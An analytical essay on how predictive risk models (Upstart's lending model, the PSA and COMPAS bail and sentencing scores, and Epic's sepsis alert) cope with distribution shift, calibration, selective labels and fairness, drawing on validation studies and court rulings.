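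Upstart's *Parallel Timing Curve Calibration* describes a faster way to check a new version of its lending model. Before the new version goes live, Upstart has it predict how every outstanding loan will perform in its remaining months. Some of these loans are in their second month, others in their twentieth or thirty-fifth, so a month later Upstart can compare the predictions with outcomes for every stage of a loan. The company claims that this cuts the wait from three years to one month "in theory", and to a few months in practice, since any single month may be unusual.

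This is a fairer test than running a new model on old data because the predictions come before the outcomes. But borrowers in their thirtieth month got their loans under an older version of the model and have already kept up with payments for more than two years, and the new version may approve different people. One month of outcomes also shows only how loans of every age perform in that month's economy, not how they will perform in next year's. Upstart explains the method with a hypothetical example and gives no figures for how accurate it has been.

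### When the stimulus ended

In August 2022, Girouard forecast the performance of the loans that institutional investors had bought from 2018 to 2021. He grouped the loans into vintages by the quarter in which they were made, and expected 12 vintages to overperform and 5 to underperform. (This total of 17 is one more than the number of quarters in four years.) He expected every vintage that the banks had kept to meet or beat its target. These were Upstart's own forecasts, and many borrowers were still repaying their loans.

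Girouard said that government stimulus had cut defaults on most kinds of loan in 2020, and that its end in late 2021 had pushed them back up. He argued that no one could expect a risk model to predict such changes reliably. Upstart aimed instead to react fastest, and to hit its target returns on average over a full credit cycle. He estimated that someone who had invested equally in every vintage would earn 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%. An investor who bought mostly in the bad quarters would earn less than that four-year average.

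He also said that, by Upstart's measure, its model had separated low-risk from high-risk borrowers with five times the precision of FICO scores across almost two million loans. He was confident that the model had "never been more accurate". This doesn't answer the complaint, because investors were losing out from the overall level of defaults, not from how the model ranked borrowers by risk. His claim that Upstart had since recalibrated the model to assume two years of a slowing economy addressed the complaint more directly.

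The closest outside test covers a different lender, LendingClub. *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2023) tracks personal loans LendingClub made between 2014 and 2019 through the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021. LendingClub's risk grades continued to predict default better than traditional measures did, which is some evidence that such models can keep working through an economic shock. But delinquencies on consumer loans at American banks fell during those years of stimulus, and Upstart's trouble came when the support stopped.

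### The tightening of 2025

Three years later Upstart had the opposite problem. Its index rose by almost 0.2 during the third quarter of 2025 before falling back, and in response the model approved fewer people, charged higher rates and offered smaller loans. The conversion rate, roughly the share of applications that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, while applications reached their highest level in more than three years. Upstart (2026) later changed its definition of the rate, so newer figures aren't comparable.

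Upstart made about 428,000 loans that quarter. At the earlier conversion rate, the same applications would have produced roughly 69,000 more. The model may not explain the whole difference, because Upstart's marketing had also attracted people who were less likely to qualify, but Girouard called the model's caution "pretty much the dominant driver".

On the call, Girouard said that the model was "maybe overreacting", but he thought this was better than underreacting, since the model had gone back to normal once the signals did. When an analyst asked about rivals that were growing faster, he replied that in Upstart's view "the model is always right" and that the company doesn't overrule it. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that a future version would be a little less responsive. Paul Gu, then the technology chief, conceded that in hindsight one could call the episode "a bit of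 a false negative".

American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported a 14.8% fall in Upstart's share price. John Hecht, an analyst at Jefferies, found the company's explanation "confusing" and out of line with the rest of the market. David Scharf of Citizens questioned how much Upstart's model differed from those of other machine-learning lenders, and thought that such "bumps or misreads" made investors' returns less certain.

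Other lenders didn't tighten, which is a reason to doubt the signal, though they may have been slower to see it. The index's later fall doesn't prove that the rise was false, because risk may really have risen for two months. The loans made that quarter can partly test this. If far fewer of them default than the model predicted, the model overstated the risk, but there will be no outcomes to check for the people it refused.

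Girouard's preference for overreacting also depends on who is harmed. Investors lose money when the model reacts too late. If it reacts too strongly, some applicants pay more or get no loan, and Upstart loses fees (about 6% of what it had expected that quarter). A company that depends on investors' trust would understandably prefer to overreact, but an applicant refused a loan because of a blip might disagree.

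### Reacting late or reacting to noise

No lender can fully escape this trade-off. A lender with 10,000 outstanding loans, 1% of which default each month in a normal economy, would expect 100 defaults a month. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 (√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10). An index based on a single month's defaults would therefore range between about 0.8 and 1.2 even if the economy didn't change. Averaging the last four months would halve the noise, narrowing the range to between 0.9 and 1.1.

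Averaging delays the adjustment. If the true default rate suddenly rises by half, the four-month average will be only 1.125 times its earlier level after one month and 1.25 times after two. It takes four months to reach 1.5 times, and until then the lender underprices every new loan.

Upstart has much more data than this, with 98 million repayments on record by late 2025. But Gu explained that the model also looks for changes in particular groups, such as federal employees or service workers, and estimates for small groups are noisy even when the whole sample is large. He blamed part of the 2025 tightening on this sampling error and said Upstart had found ways to cut it by about half.

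Halving the error by simple averaging takes four times as many loans or months. Better statistical methods can sometimes do it with less data, for instance by using data on similar groups to steady the estimate for a small group. Gu spoke only of "some techniques", so it isn't clear whether the steadier model will also be slower to respond in the next downturn. The index has moved little lately. Upstart (2026) gave readings of 1.50 in September 2026 and 1.49 in October, before the rise to 1.53 and the return to 1.49 in December. Either less noise or a calmer economy would explain this.

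### PDx, a model that competes with its replacements

As an alternative, *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) proposes replacing a lender's model whenever a newer one does better. Each month, the system trains four types of model on recent loans. It does this in two ways, either adding the new loans to all the old ones or dropping the oldest to make room. It then tests the new models and the current one on the latest loans with known outcomes and uses whichever does best, with people overseeing the choice.

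Amed and colleagues simulated this on three sets of past loans and compared it with a model that never changed. They ran 12 rounds of updates, monthly for the personal and two-wheeler loans and quarterly for the small-business loans. The results are in AUC:

| Loans | First round | Unchanged model, round 12 | PDx, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub personal loans | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
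| US small-business loans | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Two-wheeler loans in India | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

(The paper's summary gives 0.725 for PDx on the two-wheeler loans. The 0.628 in its monthly results fits the improvement of about three points that it reports.)

Updating helped in all three cases, but on the two-wheeler loans it recovered only about half of what the unchanged model lost. The system can also respond to random variation. In one round, the two best models for the LendingClub loans scored 0.687 and 0.686 in the test used to choose between them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

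More importantly, these figures measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, not whether its predicted default rates are accurate. About 18.6% of the LendingClub loans used for training went bad, compared with 11.8% of those in the simulated production period. A model that kept predicting an average of 18.6% would have overstated the risk by more than half, possibly with no drop in its AUC. PDx also counts a LendingClub loan as a default only if the borrower falls 90 days behind within a year, so even its newest training data are a year old. Upstart's monthly predictions are meant to shorten that delay. Like most research on lending, the study covers only approved loans.

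### Whether the model ever declines to judge

PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports the company's figure that 91% of its loans in the third quarter of 2025 went through without any human work on Upstart's side. Upstart (2026) still puts the share above 90%. The share counts only completed loans and leaves out everyone the software refused, so it doesn't measure the model's coverage.

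When people do step in, it seems to be because of paperwork. Gu told investors that automatic approvals of home loans had grown from less than 1% in June 2025 to about 20% in October. He explained that home loans involve more requirements and less standardised documents, and that Upstart had begun to use AI to do the work of its human document reviewers. A reviewer who checks a payslip is confirming the facts that go into the model, not taking over a case because the model can't estimate the risk.

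Upstart also had at least one fixed limit. Di Maggio and colleagues report that it automatically turned down applicants whose debt-to-income ratio (normally monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income) was above 50%. This rule rejected applicants without sending them to a human underwriter, whereas Fannie Mae's "Out of Scope" result can lead to human review. None of these accounts mentions a rule for declining to judge an applicant because the model's training data included too few similar people.

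A lender can instead respond to uncertainty by charging a higher rate or offering a smaller loan. This can work for uncertainty about the economy, which affects many loans at once and which the index is meant to measure. It doesn't help when the model gives an unusual applicant a confident but wrong number, because the lender then has no sign that the number is uncertain.

In 2022, some of the banks and investors that funded loans through Upstart paused or reduced their lending, and the company forecast a 25% fall in revenue from one quarter to the next. Girouard attributed this to an unexpectedly strong fear of losses and maintained that the model was well calibrated. The funders had stopped acting on probabilities they no longer trusted, which is a very crude form of abstention. They could not identify the applicants the model had misjudged, so good borrowers lost access to the money along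 with bad ones, and a pause in funding does not lead to a second review of anyone's application. Upstart responded by seeking long-term commitments from its funders. These should keep loans available in a downturn, but they also make it harder for funders to stop when they doubt the model's probabilities.

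## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Upstart adjusts its predictions to the economy every month, but the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the risk score that American courts use most at bail hearings, is a fixed table of points. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial, and on what conditions. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities across at least 26 states have adopted the PSA to inform that decision. Some judges see other scores at sentencing, the best known of which is COMPAS, a commercial product.

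### How the PSA turns a record into a recommendation

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Its nine factors are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Court staff can find all of this in official records, which appealed to Multnomah County, Oregon, because its staff had too little time for the interviews its previous tool required (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026, *Evidence to Move Forward*).

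The PSA has one scale for missing court and one for a new arrest, both running from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Take a 21-year-old charged with theft who has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. Her points are:

| Factor | Missed-court scale | New-arrest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
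| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total points | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 |
| Score | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

On the violence scale she has two points, and the flag needs four.

Each jurisdiction then draws up its own grid to convert the two scores into a recommendation. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, scores of 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest lead to a recommendation of release at the highest of four supervision levels. Until April 2023, the riskiest cells of that grid read "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". The courts then relabelled them as the highest supervision level, on the grounds that the tool was meant to set conditions for people whom a judge had already decided to release. Nearly 18% of the cases examined in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson,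 2024) fell in those cells. Multnomah's judges use the scores only to choose how closely to monitor a released defendant, from no reporting to a weekly phone call and perhaps a monthly visit.

Like a credit score, a PSA score ranks people but doesn't give a probability. To know how risky a "4" is, a judge needs the local failure rate among people who scored 4.

### One score in four places

Those rates come from four recent validation studies. Three cover Bernalillo, Pennington and Multnomah counties. The fourth, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), tested the PSA in two other New Mexico judicial districts. The first table covers missed court dates.

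| | Bernalillo | Two other New Mexico districts | Pennington | Multnomah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 22,387 | 10,872 | 4,570 | 7,077 |
| Period | July 2017 to June 2023 | 2019 to 2024 | June 2018 to December 2021 | June 2023 to December 2025 |
| Missed a court date | 25.1% | 24.0% | 37.2% | about 25% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Missed, at score 1 | 10.8% | 10.0% | 32.9% | 14.5% |
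| Missed, at score 2 | 15.5% | 16.8% | 30.9% | 25.5% |
| Missed, at score 3 | 23.7% | 27.2% | 35.8% | 27.8% |
| Missed, at score 4 | 30.4% | 36.7% | 36.3% | 35.3% |
| Missed, at score 5 | 37.6% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 43.6% |
| Missed, at score 6 | 45.3% | 51.5% | 41.4% | 43.2% |

(Bernalillo's rates by score are calculated from the study's case counts, and Multnomah's overall rate is an estimate from its rates by score. The two-district study gives its end date as 2024 in one place and June 2023 in another.)

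The new-arrest scale ranks people more consistently, but its scores don't travel any better:

| | Bernalillo | Two other New Mexico districts | Pennington |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest or charge | 19.2% | 20.0% | 37.1% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Rate at score 1 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Rate at score 3 | 18.7% | 20.3% | 30.9% |
| Rate at score 6 | 30.2% | 40.4% | 49.7% |

The same score does not mean the same risk in every place. A defendant in Pennington with a new-arrest score of 3 was about as likely to be arrested again as one in Bernalillo with a score of 6. Pennington's lowest-risk group also missed court dates more often than the middle group in any of the other three places.

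Some of this gap comes from how each place counts. The New Mexico studies cover only felony cases, whereas a misdemeanour was the most serious charge in 56% of Pennington's. Multnomah counts a missed court date only if the court issued a warrant. Somebody whose case lasts a year also has more chances to fail than somebody whose case lasts a month, and Pennington's records don't show how long people were free. A judge sees only the score, and these differences are one reason it is hard to interpret.

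The AUC doesn't show these differences. The two New Mexico districts have the highest AUC in the first table, but half of the people scoring 5 there missed court, compared with 38% in Bernalillo. Severson and Ferguson found similar AUCs across racial groups and took this as a sign that the tool was "well-calibrated". That conclusion depends on comparing failure rates at each score. They also made that comparison and mostly found no significant differences by race.

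A factor that predicts new offences in one place may not predict them in another. Being 22 or younger adds two points to the new-arrest scale. In Bernalillo, however, age had almost no correlation with new offences, and Severson and Ferguson suggest reducing its points or dropping it. In the other two districts, Severson and colleagues found that age was the most important factor on that scale. This looks like conditional shift within a single state.

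### Bail reform and outdated predictions

Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, warned that bail reform would make risk scores out of date and cause them to overstate risk, producing what they called "zombie predictions". Many places were adopting the scores along with changes meant to help people succeed on release, such as text reminders of court dates. Tools fitted to older cases would reflect how often people failed without that help, so judges would detain or supervise people because of dangers that the reforms had already reduced.

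*Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports that text reminders cut missed court dates by 21% among people summoned for low-level offences in New York City. If reminders had the same effect on a group with a 30% risk of missing court, that risk would fall to about 24% while their risk scores stayed the same.

In Bernalillo, the error was in the opposite direction. The missed-court rate was 19.7% for cases opened before the pandemic, 29.7% for those opened during it and 33.5% for those opened after May 5, 2023. (The last figure comes from only 827 cases, all closed within weeks.) A 2019 estimate that about one defendant in five misses court would have understated the risk by a third for cases opened during the pandemic. The rate of new offences didn't change significantly.

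Severson and Ferguson think the main cause of the rise was a court order. In March 2022 the New Mexico Supreme Court required regular status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. The county held 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in the next two years, which gave defendants more hearings to miss. This probably explains much of the jump from 26.4% in the 2022 fiscal year to 36.3% in 2023. The order can't explain the earlier rise, to 27.4% in the 2021 fiscal year. Longer cases may have contributed.

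These results don't refute Koepke and Robinson, who were writing about reforms that make it easier to succeed. Without any reforms, the rate might have been even higher. Reform can also lead judges to release people they would once have jailed, which changes the mix of people at each score. A proper test would compare similar defendants with and without the reforms, or compare outcomes with the failure rate that the PSA's designers expected at each score. The four validations do neither, but they do give reason to doubt that old predictions will always overestimate risk. A court can raise its own failure rate by changing its calendar, and no factor on the PSA would reflect the change.

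The standard advice is to revalidate a tool every few years. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies recommends an interval of two to three years, and the interval is about five years in the guidelines that Zottola and colleagues cite. Bernalillo's failure rate rose by half between two periods, so five years is too long to wait. Severson and Ferguson recommend that the state courts report failure rates every year, which would cost little and would have revealed this change much sooner.

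### The people who stayed in jail

All these rates leave out defendants who stayed in jail. A person in jail can't skip a hearing and has little chance to commit a new offence. This is the same selective labels problem as in lending, but here the missing people are those a judge thought most dangerous or those who couldn't pay bail.

Severson and Ferguson excluded 9,901 Bernalillo cases because the defendant had spent no time in the community. Of the 22,387 they kept, 5,629 involved a missed court date. The rate for everyone would be 17% if none of the excluded defendants would have missed court, and 48% if all of them would have. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but the data alone can't narrow the range.

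The gap between recorded and true rates of missed court dates could be widest at the top of the scale. Suppose 100 defendants have a score of 6. A judge jails the 40 who seem least reliable, perhaps because they have nowhere to live, and 27 of the other 60 miss court, so the recorded rate is 45%. If 28 of the 40 in jail would also have missed court, the true rate for a score of 6 is 55%. If the judge was wrong about them and only 10 would have, it is 37%. High scorers who are released also often get closer monitoring, which may prevent some failures and so lower the recorded rate.

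Pennington's sample is narrower still. It began with 20,326 cases and ended with 4,570, all defendants released on a promise to return. Zottola and colleagues dropped 2,956 people who were assigned bail because the records didn't show whether they had paid it. The two-district New Mexico study's methods exclude people who stayed in custody, but its summary table lists only 83.4% of the sample as released. If the remaining cases count as successes, the published failure rates are too low.

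Differences between judges can help researchers estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, and one judge releases 60% of defendants while another releases 80%, the second judge's cases show what happens when some of the people whom the first would have jailed are released. Researchers have used this approach to compare algorithms with judges, but it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

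### Native American defendants

Pennington County began using the PSA in 2018 as part of an effort to reduce its jail population. Native Americans make up about 10% of the county's residents and half of the people in its jail. They were 63% of the cases in the validation, so the validation is an unusually good test of whether a tool built from national data works for a group that is small nationally.

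The missed-court scale failed that test. Its AUC was 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48 for Native American ones, slightly worse than guessing. The rates by score show how it went wrong:

| Missed-court score | White defendants who missed court | Native American defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 32.7% | 37.9% |
| 5 | 37.6% | 44.8% |
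| 6 | 46.7% | 40.3% |

The Native American defendants whom the tool rated safest missed court most often. Record-keeping explains part of this pattern, because staff could enter only a defendant's first failure, either a new arrest or a missed hearing. Someone arrested again before missing a hearing was therefore never recorded as missing one. High scorers are arrested more often, so this would lower their recorded missed-court rate. It can't explain the 56.7% missed-court rate among defendants with the lowest score, because it only hides missed hearings.

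One possible explanation is that state and national databases lack some tribal court records, so a clean record is less informative for these defendants. Another is that some live far from the courthouse, which the PSA doesn't record. The study tested neither explanation, but it found that the scale for new arrests was still predictive, though less so than for white defendants (an AUC of 0.61 against 0.65).

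The results differed in Bernalillo County, where Native American defendants were 8% of the sample. The missed-court scale ranked their risk about as accurately as other defendants'. They committed fewer new offences than other defendants with the same score, as in the county's 2021 validation. After adjustment for time in the community and other factors, their odds of a new offence were about 21% lower than those of Hispanic defendants, and their odds of missing court were 36% higher. A judge who used one combined risk level for both outcomes would have been misled about each.

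Elsewhere there is too little data on Native American defendants to draw conclusions. The two-district study had no race recorded for 64.6% of its cases and identified only 275 American Indian defendants, and Multnomah's sample had 145 Native Americans. Whether the PSA works for this group therefore seems to depend on the place and on which scale a judge is reading, and a national average would have hidden both failures.

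Zottola and colleagues recommend that Pennington stop using the missed-court score to set release conditions and use it, if at all, to offer voluntary help with getting to court. This would be an abstention imposed from outside the tool, after three and a half years of cases.

### COMPAS and the dispute over false alarms

COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores people from 1 to 10 relative to a reference group. A score of 8 means that the person falls in the eighth decile of that group, not that there is an 80% chance of a new crime.

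ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were charged, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

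Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* that this was the wrong comparison, because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether they will reoffend. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant about the same thing for both groups.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

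FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk. ProPublica criticised the tool on FPR and FNR, and Northpointe defended it on PPV.

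If a risk tool has a positive predictive value of 0.60 and a false-negative rate of 0.35, its false-positive rate depends on the base rate of reoffending. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend and the tool labels 65% of them, or 325, high risk. The predictive value of 0.60 means those 325 are 60% of everyone with the label, so the tool also labels about 217 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 43%. If the base rate is 40%, the tool correctly labels 260 of the 400 people who reoffend and wrongly labels about 173 of the 600 who don't, a false-positive rate of 29%.

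Even when the tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) for both groups, their false-positive rates differ if their base rates do. In the Broward data, the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Combining these with each group's own PPV and FNR in the identity reproduces ProPublica's two false-positive rates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result, that a score calibrated within each group can't also give both groups equal error rates, outside special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates.

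A court could set a different threshold for each group to equalise the false-positive rates, but then a "high risk" label would mean a different level of risk for each group. Whether that is fairer than using a single threshold is a moral question that calibration doesn't settle. The identity also doesn't show that the base rates are right, since they count only recorded offences. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a tool can be calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit.

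The arithmetic isn't specific to race. It applies equally to two counties, or to one county before and after its base rate changes.

### What *State v. Loomis* requires

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk, the judge mentioned this at sentencing, and he received six years in prison. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept the scoring formula secret and he couldn't challenge it.

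The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can be safely supervised in the community. The court also required every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score to carry written warnings. These tell the judge that:

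- the company has treated its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors
- the scores rest on group data and identify groups at high risk, not particular individuals
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation for Wisconsin
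- its makers designed it for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The fourth warning includes a statement that such tools must be "constantly monitored and re-normed for accuracy due to changing populations and subpopulations". The court thus recognised distribution shift as a reason for caution, which top courts rarely do. But the warning only informs the judge. It doesn't require anyone to do the monitoring, and it doesn't bar a score whose reference group is out of date.

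Re-norming would also fix less than the wording suggests, because it only updates the reference group, so that a score of 8 again means the eighth decile of current offenders. If everyone's risk of reoffending had doubled since the last norming, a re-normed 8 would mean twice the risk it did before. Catching that change requires recalibrating the scores against recent outcomes. A judge who reads the warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, and so has little basis for adjusting it.

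### Whether either tool can decline to score

The PSA has no result that means "not enough information". Some jurisdictions do exclude certain cases from scoring. Pennington, for example, doesn't score people held for immigration authorities or for violating probation, and Bernalillo doesn't score people wanted on charges from elsewhere. These exclusions depend on the type of case, not on how much information there is about the defendant.

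A person without a credit history gets no FICO score, but a 30-year-old with no criminal record gets zero points on both PSA scales, which gives him the lowest possible score of 1 on each. The judge sees the same scores whether he has lived in the county all his life or arrived from another country last month. A clean record is good evidence for most people, but for the new arrival it may show only that the databases don't cover the places where he used to live.

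COMPAS can fail to return a score. ProPublica's published code removes records marked "N/A", but the cause isn't given there. An incomplete questionnaire is a likely reason. If so, the software is checking for missing answers, not whether the defendant resembles anyone in the reference group.

Multnomah County comes closest to deliberate restraint. Its staff calculate the PSA's violence flag but leave it out of the report that judges receive. Lovins and Magnuson explain that officials wanted to test the flag locally first, because other places had found that it exaggerates the risk of violence. The Bernalillo figures support that caution. Flagged defendants there went on to a new violent offence more often than others (8.7% against 4.0%), but more than nine in ten did not. For Black defendants, the flag's AUC was 0.53, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Withholding the flag for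 everyone is cruder than declining to judge individual cases, but it prevents judges from overreacting to the flag.

### What judges do with the scores

In principle, the judge makes up for these limits by noticing what the score leaves out. Judges in Bernalillo followed the recommended conditions in 79.2% of cases, set stricter ones in 12.0% and set more lenient ones in 8.8%. Defendants had lower odds of missing court when judges were stricter, and lower odds of a new offence when judges were more lenient. The second finding might mean that judges spotted people who were safer than their scores suggested. Severson and Ferguson caution that these are correlations, and stricter conditions may themselves have improved attendance.

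The best evidence on whether the PSA changes decisions is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). In the 1,891 cases analysed, chance determined whether the judge received the PSA report. Providing the report had little overall effect on bail decisions or defendants' later conduct. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, and no sign that it changed racial differences.

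In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, a later analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA did not help judges reserve cash bail for people who would otherwise have failed. Decisions made by the PSA alone would have been less accurate than the judge's own, as would those made by a large language model they tested as a substitute. The trial covered only one county, and the result may not hold for judges who are less careful or more rushed.

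*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk score. When the law took effect, the state was using an earlier tool, not the PSA. Bail practice changed markedly at first, but releases rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences also increased somewhat.

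Still, risk scores only have to do better than a judge without one, and there is strong evidence that they can. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and used differences in leniency between judges to account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. In their simulation, following the model would have cut failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more failures. Failure mainly meant missing court, the outcome that New York judges were supposed to consider. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

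These findings are less contradictory than they look because they concern different tools. The New York model used far more detail than the PSA's nine factors and learned from the city's own cases, whereas the PSA applies one national points table. The New York study also simulated a court that always follows the model, which real judges don't do. Its result is good evidence that unaided judges make avoidable mistakes, but much weaker evidence that giving them a PSA score will prevent those mistakes.

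*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used differences between judges to measure whether their extra knowledge improves decisions when they override an algorithm. It found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant facts it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

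To use this result, a court would need to find out which of its judges are in the 10%, which means recording every override, the reason for it and what the defendant then did. Judges in Pennington County can also override the PSA, and Zottola and colleagues recommended that the county start tracking how often judges do so, for whom and why.

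## The Epic sepsis alert in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model gives every adult in the hospital a new score every 15 minutes and alerts the staff when a score crosses a threshold. A judge, by contrast, sees a defendant's PSA score once, at the bail hearing. The sepsis model's maker, Epic Systems, sells patient-record software to many American hospitals. It had 42% of the acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

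Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It plays a part in about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Early sepsis is hard to recognise because a fast pulse or a fever can have many other causes, so most hospitals screen for it in some way. In a 2022 survey, CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*, 65% of hospitals reported using automatic alerts based on a simple checklist of signs of inflammation.

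### From the patient's record to an alert

Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies values from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The values include vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient is receiving antibiotics. Epic fitted the weights to records from three health care organisations.

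Epic's sepsis score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Karandeep Singh, who evaluated the model at the University of Michigan (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6. If the scores were calibrated, a patient who scored exactly 6 would have a 6% chance of sepsis, so the hospital would be accepting about 16 unnecessary checks for each useful one at that score.

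### The Michigan validation of 2021

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases at the threshold of 6. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

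| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 | 12.1% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 | 5.4% |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 | 6.6% |

About one in eight patients the model flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already spotted many of these 843 patients, and an alert might have helped only the 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of the sepsis patients whose treatment was late.

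False alerts also burden staff. MedCity News (2021) quotes a concern that the warnings caused nurses "moral distress" because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient.

Wong and his co-authors compared predicted with observed risks on calibration plots and judged the calibration poor. They also found that clinicians who rechecked a patient every time the score passed 6 would have made 109 checks for each patient who developed sepsis within four hours. That is a rate of 0.9%, while the scores implied at least 6% over six hours. The extra two hours are very unlikely to account for the difference. Lowering all the scores could have corrected this error, but not the model's poor ranking of patients, which is why it missed so many cases.

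### Epic's reply and the meaning of "sepsis"

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" setup with a low threshold and without the tuning a hospital should do first, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold can also make alerts less timely. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that this happened in a later study, which used a threshold several points above what most hospitals choose. The complaint about tuning was more reasonable, and Epic built local tuning into its next version.

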